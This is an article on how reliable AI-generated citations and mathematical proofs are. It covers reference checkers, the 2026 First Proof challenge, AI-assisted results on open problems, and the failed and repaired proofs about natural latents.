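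Search tools built for academics avoid most invented references. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, describes a typical design. The system retrieves records from an index and labels them, and the model drafts an answer that cites only the labels. Ordinary code then checks that each label belongs to a retrieved record and fills in the title, authors and year from that record. The model cannot invent a reference because it never writes one. Errors in the index still get through, and the model can misdescribe what a paper proves.

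Few people have measured how often AI literature-search tools fail in 2026. Tay took 50 references each from two of them, Consensus and Undermind, and ran them through an automated checker, which matched 93 with confidence. Of those, 14 had minor errors such as a wrong year. The other seven references were real works with faulty records, so none of the 100 was invented. With a sample of that size, the true rate of invented references could still be as high as about 3 percent. The test was informal, and it does not cover general chatbots, which can search the web and still write a reference from memory. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise in fakes from mid-2024 may reflect the spread of assistants that search the web and generate citations automatically.

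### Four errors, from easiest to hardest to catch

**The paper does not exist.** A reader can check this by searching for the exact title, first in a scholarly index and then on the web. Software can do this for a whole bibliography. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) compares several checkers on 467 faulty and 2,889 genuine references. The faulty ones include real papers cited with substantially wrong details.

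| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without search | 120 (26%) | 54 (2%) |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 (81%) | 54 (2%) |

CiteAudit's developers also built the test set. CiteAnchor, which looks up references to papers, books and web pages in different databases, raises the fewest false alarms for the number of faults it catches. But one test reference in seven was faulty, a far higher share than in real papers. At arXiv's rate of 0.39 percent, 10,000 references would include 39 fakes. With the same error rates as in the test, CiteAnchor would catch about 32 of the fakes and flag about 186 genuine references, so roughly six flags in seven would be wrong. This is why the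 conferences still needed people to review the results.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. Russinovich and colleagues used a narrower definition and rechecked suspicious cases, so their false-alarm rate should be lower. Alignment theorists may see more false alarms than most researchers because they often cite blog posts, which scholarly indexes cover poorly. İlter had to sort out 79 blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar items by hand.

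**Some faulty references point to a real paper but get its details wrong.** A missing initial does no harm, but a wrong author list can send a reader to the wrong paper or credit the wrong people. Of 423 faulty references that Tong and colleagues examined, 252 could each be traced to a single real work, and in 185 of those only the authors were wrong. Catching such errors requires opening the paper and comparing every field, including the authors. Two of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's study had the correct arXiv number of a real paper but an altered title and invented or added authors, so a program that tests only whether the number works would approve them. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine fabrications that İlter classed as recombinations of real papers. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes an extra step in which a second model compares the two records if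 an identifier leads to a real paper whose title looks different.

**The paper is real but does not support the claim.** A database search won't catch this error, so someone has to compare the relevant passage with the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than nonexistent papers, and describe reliable automatic detection as an open problem. Some newer tools, such as SemanticCite, read the full text and grade how well it supports each claim. A theorist can make the comparison easier by asking the model for the theorem number and exact wording along with the title.

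**The theorem is real, but one of its conditions is missing.** This is the hardest of the four to notice, because the source is genuine and does contain a theorem on the right subject. The optional stopping theorem, a standard result in probability, shows what can go wrong. It concerns martingales, which are sequences of random amounts M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. A gambler's winnings from fair bets are an example. Let τ be the round at which the gambler stops, under a rule that uses only past results. In one version, the theorem states:

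If there is a fixed number N such that τ ≤ N in every case, then E[M_τ] = E[M₀].

By the optional stopping theorem, no rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable on average, provided the quitting time N meets a certain condition. Suppose a model quotes the theorem from a real textbook but leaves out the condition on N. A gambler who starts with $0, bets $1 on each flip of a fair coin and quits on first being $1 ahead will get there with probability 1, so the expected final winnings are $1. The shortened theorem implies that they equal the starting $0, which gives 1 = 0.

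Restoring the condition removes the contradiction. If the gambler must quit after at most three flips, the winnings are +$1 with probability 5/8, −$1 with probability 2/8 and −$3 with probability 1/8. The average is (5 − 2 − 3)/8 = 0, as the theorem requires. Without a limit on flips, the gambler can keep playing until they recover the loss.

The omission is harder to spot because it doesn't always matter. A Bayesian agent's probability for a claim is also a martingale under the agent's own expectations, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Another version of the theorem covers bounded martingales, even when τ has no fixed limit. So if someone shows the agent evidence and stops at a moment of their choosing, the agent's expected final probability still equals its starting one. A theorist who applied the shortened theorem to beliefs would reach a true conclusion, and might then trust the theorem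 in a proof about an agent that can run up unlimited debts, where it fails.

An author can check a cited theorem by copying its full statement from the source and proving that each condition holds in the case at hand. Lean enforces this for theorems in Mathlib, because a user cannot apply one without proving its conditions. An author who instead adds the theorem as an axiom with conditions missing loses that protection. None of the checkers in the table looks for missing conditions. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, models often found real statements that did not justify the next step, which suggests that theorists should expect such errors.

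### Why errors that a search would catch reached print

One of Russinovich and colleagues' scans cost about four cents per paper, so cost does not explain why invented references get through review. But reviewers often have many papers to read in little time, on topics they do not know well, and a typical paper in Sakai and colleagues' sample has 39 references. About two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references. At arXiv's rate, a reader who looked up every reference would find about one fake in every 256, or one every six or seven papers. Most readers would stop checking after several bibliographies with no fakes.

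Tay cites a survey from *GhostCite* (2026) in which 41.5 percent of 97 researchers copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. Some of those entries may already be wrong. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works listed in Google Scholar that match no real publication and appear there only because other papers cite them. A quick search can therefore make an invented reference look real. Partly for this reason, Sakai and colleagues argue that conferences should not punish authors solely because a paper contains an invented reference.

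Experts can also miss invented references when they check for them. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that chatbots hallucinate and checked every reference, but he missed a fake one that the chatbot had added. The journal's editor caught it. The incident led Topaz to audit 2.5 million biomedical papers.

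Telling reviewers to look for invented references helps only partly. The NeurIPS papers that Russinovich and colleagues audited had passed reviewers who were given that instruction. ACL's reviewers caught many fakes, but more than 100 accepted papers still contained them. Journals do little better. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

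These figures show how often people fail to check references, not how often they check and miss something. Reviewers may well read a theorem more carefully than a bibliography, so the rates do not carry over to proofs, but they do weaken the assumption that somebody would have noticed a mistake. Finding a missing condition takes much longer than checking a title, and no tested program can tell a reviewer which of 39 references to start with. The theorist who first takes the theorem from the model is best placed to catch a missing condition. That theorist can write down the full statement and its location in the source, and mark where the new proof establishes each condition, so that later readers don't have to search the whole source.

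## Research mathematics: from the First Proof challenge to the results of autumn 2026

A flawed proof takes far longer to check than an invented reference. Until 2026 there was little systematic evidence of how often models produce flawed proofs on research questions, and most tests used competition problems. *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions that had come up in the research of eleven mathematicians, who had answered them but not published the answers. The mathematicians posted their proofs in encrypted form so that no model could find them on the web or in its training data. Anyone could submit proofs from February 5 to February 13, 2026.

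### The first round

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an unreleased model's attempts at all ten problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about five survived expert review. Scientific American reported that mathematicians had given the model "expert feedback" during the week, although the rules did not allow human mathematical input. The magazine described most of the other entrants' submissions as "very convincing nonsense".

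Google's entry was Aletheia, the agent that had worked through 700 Erdős problems two months earlier. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that they pasted in the questions unchanged and did not intervene until the answers were final. They ran two versions of the agent, built on different Gemini models. Both answered the same six questions and returned nothing for the other four. The team then consulted at least two mathematicians about each problem. Some of these mathematicians were affiliated with Google.

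| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Fatally flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The team reports six correct answers out of ten, counting the better of the two versions of each. It acknowledges using its own expertise to choose between them. A user with only version A would have received six confidently worded proofs, two of which were bad.

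Version A's answer to problem 7 is flawed because it leaves out a condition, as the shortened optional stopping theorem does. The argument uses the Euler characteristic, which for a shape built from simple pieces is the number of points minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, and so on, with alternating signs, through the higher dimensions. Suppose a symmetry of the shape swaps every piece with a different one. The pieces then come in pairs, so if there are finitely many, the Euler characteristic is even. For example, a circle made of two points and two arcs has Euler characteristic 2 − 2 = 0. Gluing two hemispheres onto that circle makes a sphere, with Euler characteristic 2 − 2 + 2 = 2.

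Version A applied this rule to spaces that may need infinitely many pieces. If the construction of the sphere continues forever, the count becomes 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 + …, which has no sum. In such cases, mathematicians calculate the Euler characteristic from the holes in the space. The infinite-dimensional sphere has no holes, so its Euler characteristic is 1, the same as a single point's, even though its pieces come in pairs. This sphere is not one of the spaces in problem 7, but it shows why the rule needs a finiteness condition. The organizers described this trap in their comments on the problem.

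Aletheia's own checks did not catch the error. In the last step, a Gemini model acted as a journal reviewer and marked each solution as correct, fixable or wrong. It discarded an attempt by version B at problem 3, but it marked the proof for problem 7 as fixable, and the revised proof still contained the error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a later attempt to find the error with GPT-5.4. The model was easily distracted by an unstated convention that specialists take for granted. To test whether it could find the real error, the researchers wrote out the convention and removed the second half of the proof.

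The disagreement over problem 8 was instead about whether a journal would accept a proof with so little detail after minor revisions. None of the seven experts found an error, though most thought some steps were sketchy. Whether an informal proof counts as correct depends partly on how much work the reader is willing to do.

### Why it helps when a model declines to answer

Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to return nothing when it could not find a proof that passed its checks. They suspect that many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving power for greater accuracy, because few experts have time to check proofs. Version A, for example, submitted six answers, four of them correct. If it had also submitted wrong proofs for the other four problems, it would have solved no more of them, and readers would have had six wrong proofs to find instead of two. Wrong proofs can also take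 the longest to read, because a reader who suspects a gap has to work out whether it can be filled.

If a correct proof benefits the user by b and a wrong one harms them by c, a system's answer helps on average when its chance of being correct is above c/(b + c). When b and c are equal, this threshold is 50 percent. An alignment theorist who plans to build a year of work on a lemma might consider a false proof nine times as harmful as a true one is useful, which raises the threshold to 90 percent.

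The third round of First Proof, in October 2026, penalized wrong answers more than missing ones. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a missing answer counted as 0. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Declining avoided some penalties, but a 60 percent success rate on the problems it answered is still far too low for anyone to skip checking its answers.

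### Two rounds with referees

Harvard FAS reported that the organizers had found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to check and often could not tell how much of the work people had done. For the second round, they ran every system themselves, without human help and with a 24-hour limit. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to break up a problem and check the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three specialists read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. One with a mathematical error could pass only if the referee was so confident an expert could fix it that they saw no need to read the correction.

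At least one system solved seven of the ten problems, but no system made substantial progress on an eighth, in metric geometry. The referees noticed that many solutions explained the routine steps in great detail and treated the hardest ones only briefly. Some solutions called a key claim "standard" without proving it, or cited papers that did not contain it.

Problem 3, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, shows both what the systems could do and what they missed. It can be described with a committee whose members hold shares of the vote that add up to 1, and who each independently vote yes with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the yes votes make up at least a share p of the total with probability at least p, however the shares are divided.

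Small committees rule out many values of p. If p is between 1/2 and 1 and two members hold half the votes each, both have to vote yes, which happens with probability p², less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2 and three members hold equal shares, at least two have to vote yes, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is also less than p; for p = 0.4, it is 0.352. The inequality can therefore hold for every committee only if p is at most 1/3, exactly 1/2 or exactly 1.

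The hard case is p below 1/3. Milojević and Sudakov noticed that the question is closely related to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and concerns sums of numbers. A known partial result on the conjecture let them prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They considered this connection the main new idea. ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, found the counterexamples and proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. ProofCouncil also derived a criterion that is a case of the conjecture in slightly different form, but it did not connect the two and so missed the result for very small p. The referees passed its solution but rejected the one from a UCLA harness, which relied on a false lemma that it credited to the literature. They found a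 counterexample to the lemma and could not find the lemma in the cited papers.

The systems did best when a similar proof already existed. Several years earlier, Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For problem 2 he posed a variant with a different class of maps, so that nobody could quote his theorem directly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Two of them reused even the labels from his diagrams without citing him. Schwartz had written beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. On problem 5, about randomly driven differential equations, however, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

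In June, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. The October round had ten new problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages, and this time each was solved by at least one system. The table compares results from the two rounds for the same harness and for OpenAI's model without a harness.

| Round | System | Correct | Total cost |
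|---|---|---|---|
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one query per problem | 4 | $117 |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra, one query per problem | 7 | $36 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |

The June counts come from *ProofCouncil* (2026), which analyzes nine of the ten problems. The October announcement by First Proof (2026) implies one more correct answer for each system. By either count, a single query in October did about as well as the best harness in June, at roughly one ninetieth of the cost. ProofCouncil's two additional answers in October cost more than $900 each. Of the other entrants, MerLean got four right and Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none.

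Citations improved less than proofs. The referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative scores for exposition. A theorist who uses such a proof may therefore have to rewrite it, and will still have to search for earlier work.

First Proof excludes human help to measure what the systems can do alone, but mathematicians usually work alongside them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization algorithm devised by Yurii Nesterov. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, but the steps before each error were often useful. Ryu kept the correct parts, put them into a new prompt and tried again. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had proved a simplified case,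 and he proved the full result a few days later.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues first gave a system built on Gemini an easier case of their conjecture. The system's proof revealed a structure they had not seen and suggested how the general argument should work. They sketched that argument, and the system filled in the details. In both cases an expert decided which parts of the output to keep, so these successes do not show what a user without that expertise would have achieved.

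### Searching for a proof in Lean

Systems that write their proofs in Lean can check each attempt before a person reads it.

```lean
def oddSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq (n : Nat) : oddSum n = n * n := by
  sorry
```

The first three lines define the sum of the first n odd numbers, and the theorem states that it equals n². The model has to replace `sorry` with a proof. If the model first tries `omega`, Lean returns an error, because `omega` cannot handle a variable multiplied by itself.

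The model might then try induction, which splits the theorem into two goals. For n = 0, Lean calculates both sides and gets 0. For the other goal, the model can assume that the formula holds for n and must prove it for n + 1. It substitutes the definition and the assumption, and Lean shows what is left to prove: n·n + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)·(n + 1). The tactic `ring`, from Mathlib, proves this by multiplying out the brackets. No goals remain, so the kernel checks the finished proof.

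A research problem may have thousands of possible next steps, most of which don't lead to a proof. The model can use `sorry` as a placeholder, as human authors do, to check that the main theorem follows from an intermediate lemma before it tries to prove the lemma. Failed attempts use computing time but no expert's time. If the search runs out of money, a `sorry` remains in the file, so the system gives no answer, and it doesn't need an estimate of its own confidence to do so.

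*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes a DeepMind agent that writes its proofs in Lean and solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5 percent). Adamczewski and Bloom set a harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and each model had $300 per problem to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), or one per roughly $10,000 if it used the full budget. The other four models solved none.

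The same model got seven out of ten on First Proof, probably more because of the choice of problems than because informal proofs were allowed. Someone had already proved each First Proof statement in a few pages, whereas an open problem may have no short proof. A theorist who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true, let alone easy to prove, should expect a success rate closer to the lower figure.

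Theoretical computer science is the closest field to agent foundations that has a large test. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) contains 398 research-level problems. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 38 of them (9.5 percent) in one run and 61 in at least one of five runs. Its success rate was about the same for papers from before and after its training cutoff, so it was probably not just recalling published proofs.

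### The results of May to December 2026

Companies also ran their strongest models on problems that had been open for decades. These results show the models' best work but rarely how often they fail. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August, all with Lean proofs, Willison (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew how many other problems it had tried.

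On October 6, OpenAI published 372 results after trying about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. The model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent of the results, but by then nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

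The most famous results of the period are these.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map whenever its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. A reader can confirm a counterexample by calculating one determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

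In October, algorithms found by an internal Anthropic model disproved two assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. Computer scientists had used these assumptions since the 1990s and 2000s to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. The first, which goes back to work by Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars, was that testing whether three of n numbers add up to zero takes at least about n² steps. The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams checked, simplified and strengthened the argument in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

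Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In early November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof, and Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through and understood it.

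A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed the same month. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly prime numbers can be distributed.

On December 2 Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians usually trace to John von Neumann. Every square matrix of complex numbers maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. An internal model found an operator that does not. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed the proof checkers.

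*OpenProblemBench* (2026) reports another result from OpenAI, a proof formalized in Lean that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop infinite values in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it.

### What a solved problem leaves to do

On September 11, before several of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration on AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accept that models can solve major problems. They object that a solution "is only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required insights that others could then study and teach. In their view, a stream of true-or-false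 verdicts breaks the link between solving a problem and gaining such insights.

The October algorithms are an example. For a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the number of steps by about 1.01, before counting the overhead of the more complicated method. Nobody will use the algorithm to save 1 percent. It is valuable because it refutes an assumption and because other researchers may be able to build on the idea, which is easier now that Alman and Vassilevska Williams have simplified the proof. Alignment theorists similarly care about the argument behind a theorem. If a theorem shows that some kind of agent is safe, the people who design the agent need to know which assumptions the proof depends on and whether their system satisfies them.

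All of these problems had a fixed statement before any model attempted them. The famous ones had kept the same wording for years or decades, and thousands of people had read it, so they were unlikely to be misread in the way that spoiled 50 of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems. Alignment theorists, by contrast, often revise a definition several times while they try to prove something about it. Their concepts may also be new, but the evidence suggests that novelty is a smaller obstacle. Problem 7 of First Proof's second round concerned a space that Sucharit Sarkar and his coauthors had only just defined. Sarkar expected the difficulty to be understanding the definition, but ProofCouncil solved the problem. Sarkar's group had already written down a complete definition, though, and much of alignment theory still lacks one.

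The problems also came from mature fields. A model could adapt Schwartz's proof because Schwartz had published it, and the organizers could recruit three qualified referees for every question. Agent foundations has few theorems to adapt and few people who could referee a new one. The field also needs new definitions and conjectures at least as much as proofs. There is no equivalent test of whether AI systems can produce those, and Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposals for one.

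## The natural latents theorem: a false proof by people, a checked proof by machine

People and language models have both tried to prove a central conjecture about natural latents, the summaries that Wentworth and Lorell study. The two researchers published a proof in August 2025. Two readers found a fatal error in it that October, and nobody managed to repair the proof. Lorell followed with a machine-checked proof in August 2026.

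### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

In Wentworth and Lorell's problem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X and Y. Alice explains the observations with a hidden quantity A, and Bob explains them with a different one, B. Alice wants to know when A is guaranteed to be a function of B, whichever B Bob uses.

In information theory, the entropy H(X) is the average number of bits it takes to describe X. It is close to the average length of the shortest possible code for the outcomes, as Harwood explains in *Condensation* (2026). If days are sunny half of the time, cloudy a quarter, rainy an eighth and snowy an eighth, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 describe a day in 1.75 bits on average, which is exactly the entropy.

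H(X|Y) is the average number of bits needed to describe X to someone who already knows Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits that knowing Y saves, H(X) − H(X|Y). For example, suppose X is the fair coin and Y is the copy that is wrong one time in ten. Someone without the copy needs 1 bit per flip to learn X, while someone with it needs only 0.4690 bits per flip over a long series, because a list of the copy's errors is enough to recover X. The mutual information is therefore 0.5310 bits per flip.

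Wentworth and Lorell assume that B mediates between X and Y, so its mediation error, I(X;Y|B), is zero or close to it. They prove that Alice then has her guarantee exactly when A is a natural latent, meaning that A also mediates and can be worked out from either X or Y alone. The second condition is necessary because Bob is free to use X itself as his hidden quantity. X mediates, since someone who knows X learns nothing more about Y by hearing X again, so A has to be a function of X. By the same argument, A has to be a function of Y.

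The other direction follows from one inequality:

H(A|B) ≤ I(X;Y|B) + H(A|X) + H(A|Y)

The left side is the number of bits that someone who knows Bob's quantity, B, still has to learn about Alice's, A. X would supply all but at most H(A|X) of them. Y determines A to within H(A|Y) bits, so apart from those bits, whatever X reveals about A it also reveals about Y. Someone who knows B can learn at most I(X;Y|B) bits about Y from X, so X would supply at most H(A|Y) + I(X;Y|B) bits about A. If all three terms on the right are zero, B determines A, and if they are small, it nearly does.

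In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines her note, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. If Bob thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias, the inequality guarantees that his concept leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Carol's.

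### Random latents and the conjecture

Many natural concepts fail this strict test. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose bumps. If you know the temperature, looking at the mirror doesn't help you predict whether you have goose bumps. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, but you still don't know it to the nearest degree.

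The temperature V therefore has small errors I(V;X|Y) and I(V;Y|X), which measure how much information about V each observation adds once the other is known. Alignment theorists call such a V a stochastic natural latent. But the temperature has large errors H(V|X) and H(V|Y), which measure how much uncertainty about V remains after a single observation. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the deterministic natural latent, for which these errors must also be small.

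A stochastic latent doesn't guarantee that Bob's concept determines Alice's, because she could attach an unrelated random number to V without changing any of the stochastic errors, and Bob's concept would not determine that number. But stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too. In the mirror example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs.

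The theorem that Lorell eventually proved is as follows. There is a constant C such that, for all X and Y with finitely many values, some function W of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|W) + H(W|X) + H(W|Y) ≤ C × [ I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X) ]

for every random summary V. The same C has to work however many values X and Y can take.

The coin and its faulty copy show why C cannot be 1. When X and Y agree, let V equal their shared value 95 percent of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, let V take either value with equal probability.

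| Summary | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| X itself | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |
| The random V | 0.0791 | 0.1904 | 0.2695 |

No deterministic summary of this pair has a sum below 0.4690, which is 1.74 times V's. The random summary V does better because, when X and Y disagree, there is no way to tell from them which value is the better guide, and V doesn't have to be determined by either one.

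### The proof of August 2025

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, and said they would accept errors two or three times as large. One person who attempted the problem gave it to Gemini, which did not produce a proof. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on it themselves and announced a proof on 22 August.

In the first half of their argument, they replaced V with a "resampled" version, a new value drawn at random from the distribution of V given Y. The new summary depends on X only through Y, so one of its redundancy errors is exactly zero. In the second half, they looked for a summary of this kind in which no error could be reduced without increasing another. They showed that its values fall into groups, and that merging the values in each group leaves a deterministic summary.

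All of this worked only if resampling didn't make the other errors much worse. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) presented a proof that the other redundancy error grows to at most 9 times the larger of the two original errors.

The 9 comes from an argument about distance. The errors are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure the extra code length needed to describe data from one distribution with a code designed for another. KL divergence does not behave like a distance, because the divergences along a detour through a third distribution can add up to less than the direct divergence. Wentworth and Lorell therefore switched to the Hellinger distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities. They connected the start and end of the resampling by three steps, each of length at most d, so the total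 distance is at most 3d. The error scales with the square of the distance, so it grows by a factor of at most 9.

For two nearly identical distributions, the KL divergence is about twice the squared Hellinger distance, so the switch is harmless. To get to that case, Wentworth and Lorell replaced V with a new summary that equals V with a small probability z and is blank otherwise. This multiplies all the redundancy errors by z and leaves their ratios unchanged, so it seemed enough to prove the result for tiny errors.

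But the approximation holds only if each outcome has about the same probability under both distributions, and tiny errors do not guarantee that. Hiding V shrinks both probabilities without changing their ratio. Suppose an outcome has probability zp under one distribution and zq under the other, and everything else is blank. For small z, the KL divergence in natural units is about z(p ln(p/q) − p + q) and the squared Hellinger distance is about z(√p − √q)². Dividing the first by the second cancels z, so making z smaller does not bring the result closer to 2. If p is 1 percent larger than q, the result is 2.00, as the proof assumed. If p is 100 times q, it is 4.5, and if p is a million times q, it is 12.8.

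Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* how they found the flaw in the proof. They had planned to try for the bounty themselves, but when the proof appeared first, they decided to work through it for practice and to improve the constant. After about 20 hours, they had a numerical example in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10, which led them to the invalid step.

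Harwood and Gillen did not believe the example at first. It put nearly all of the probability on a single outcome, where ordinary computer arithmetic is unreliable, and one of them spent a full day looking for a mistake in the code. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples and had also attributed them to numerical error. Harwood and Gillen confirmed the example using software that can calculate to any number of digits. Later examples made the factor as large as one likes, so the lemma is false whatever constant is used.

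Numerical evidence had also misled the original authors. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* includes a computer search for the worst case, which found a factor of only about 4. This result was consistent with the false lemma because the search did not reach the extreme distributions where the lemma fails.

After checking the example, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80 percent likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The translation theorem still held, because the inequality behind it doesn't involve resampling.

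### Attempts at a repair

A language model helped with one of the first attempts. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what happens when a distribution is forced to satisfy one redundancy condition exactly, and then the other. After an evening of "back and forth" with a model, they proved that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from applying each condition separately. The short proof combines a standard inequality with some algebra, but it did not repair the theorem. The experience gave one of them a small reason to think better of models as collaborators.

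On 31 October, Lorell proved a version of the resampling lemma with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. No outcome can be more than twice as likely under one distribution as under the average, which rules out the extreme ratios that had broken the first proof. The square root of the divergence is a true distance, so Lorell could add up the steps without switching to another measure. With this measure, each error after resampling is at most 5 times the sum of the original errors.

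This repair was partial. Almost all of Wentworth and Lorell's other results use KL divergences, and Lorell wrote that they were not sure whether they could or should switch everything over. One reader had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a program to look for counterexamples to the new lemma. The program found none, but the reader had not read the code.

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original conjecture. By January 2026, they had a nearly complete proof for the case where X and Y are both fair coins. The worst ratio in that case is about 1.82, which the random summary in the table reaches if the copy is wrong 11 percent of the time instead of 10. Searches over other pairs of variables with two or three values each found no worse ratio, which they considered moderately strong evidence for the conjecture.

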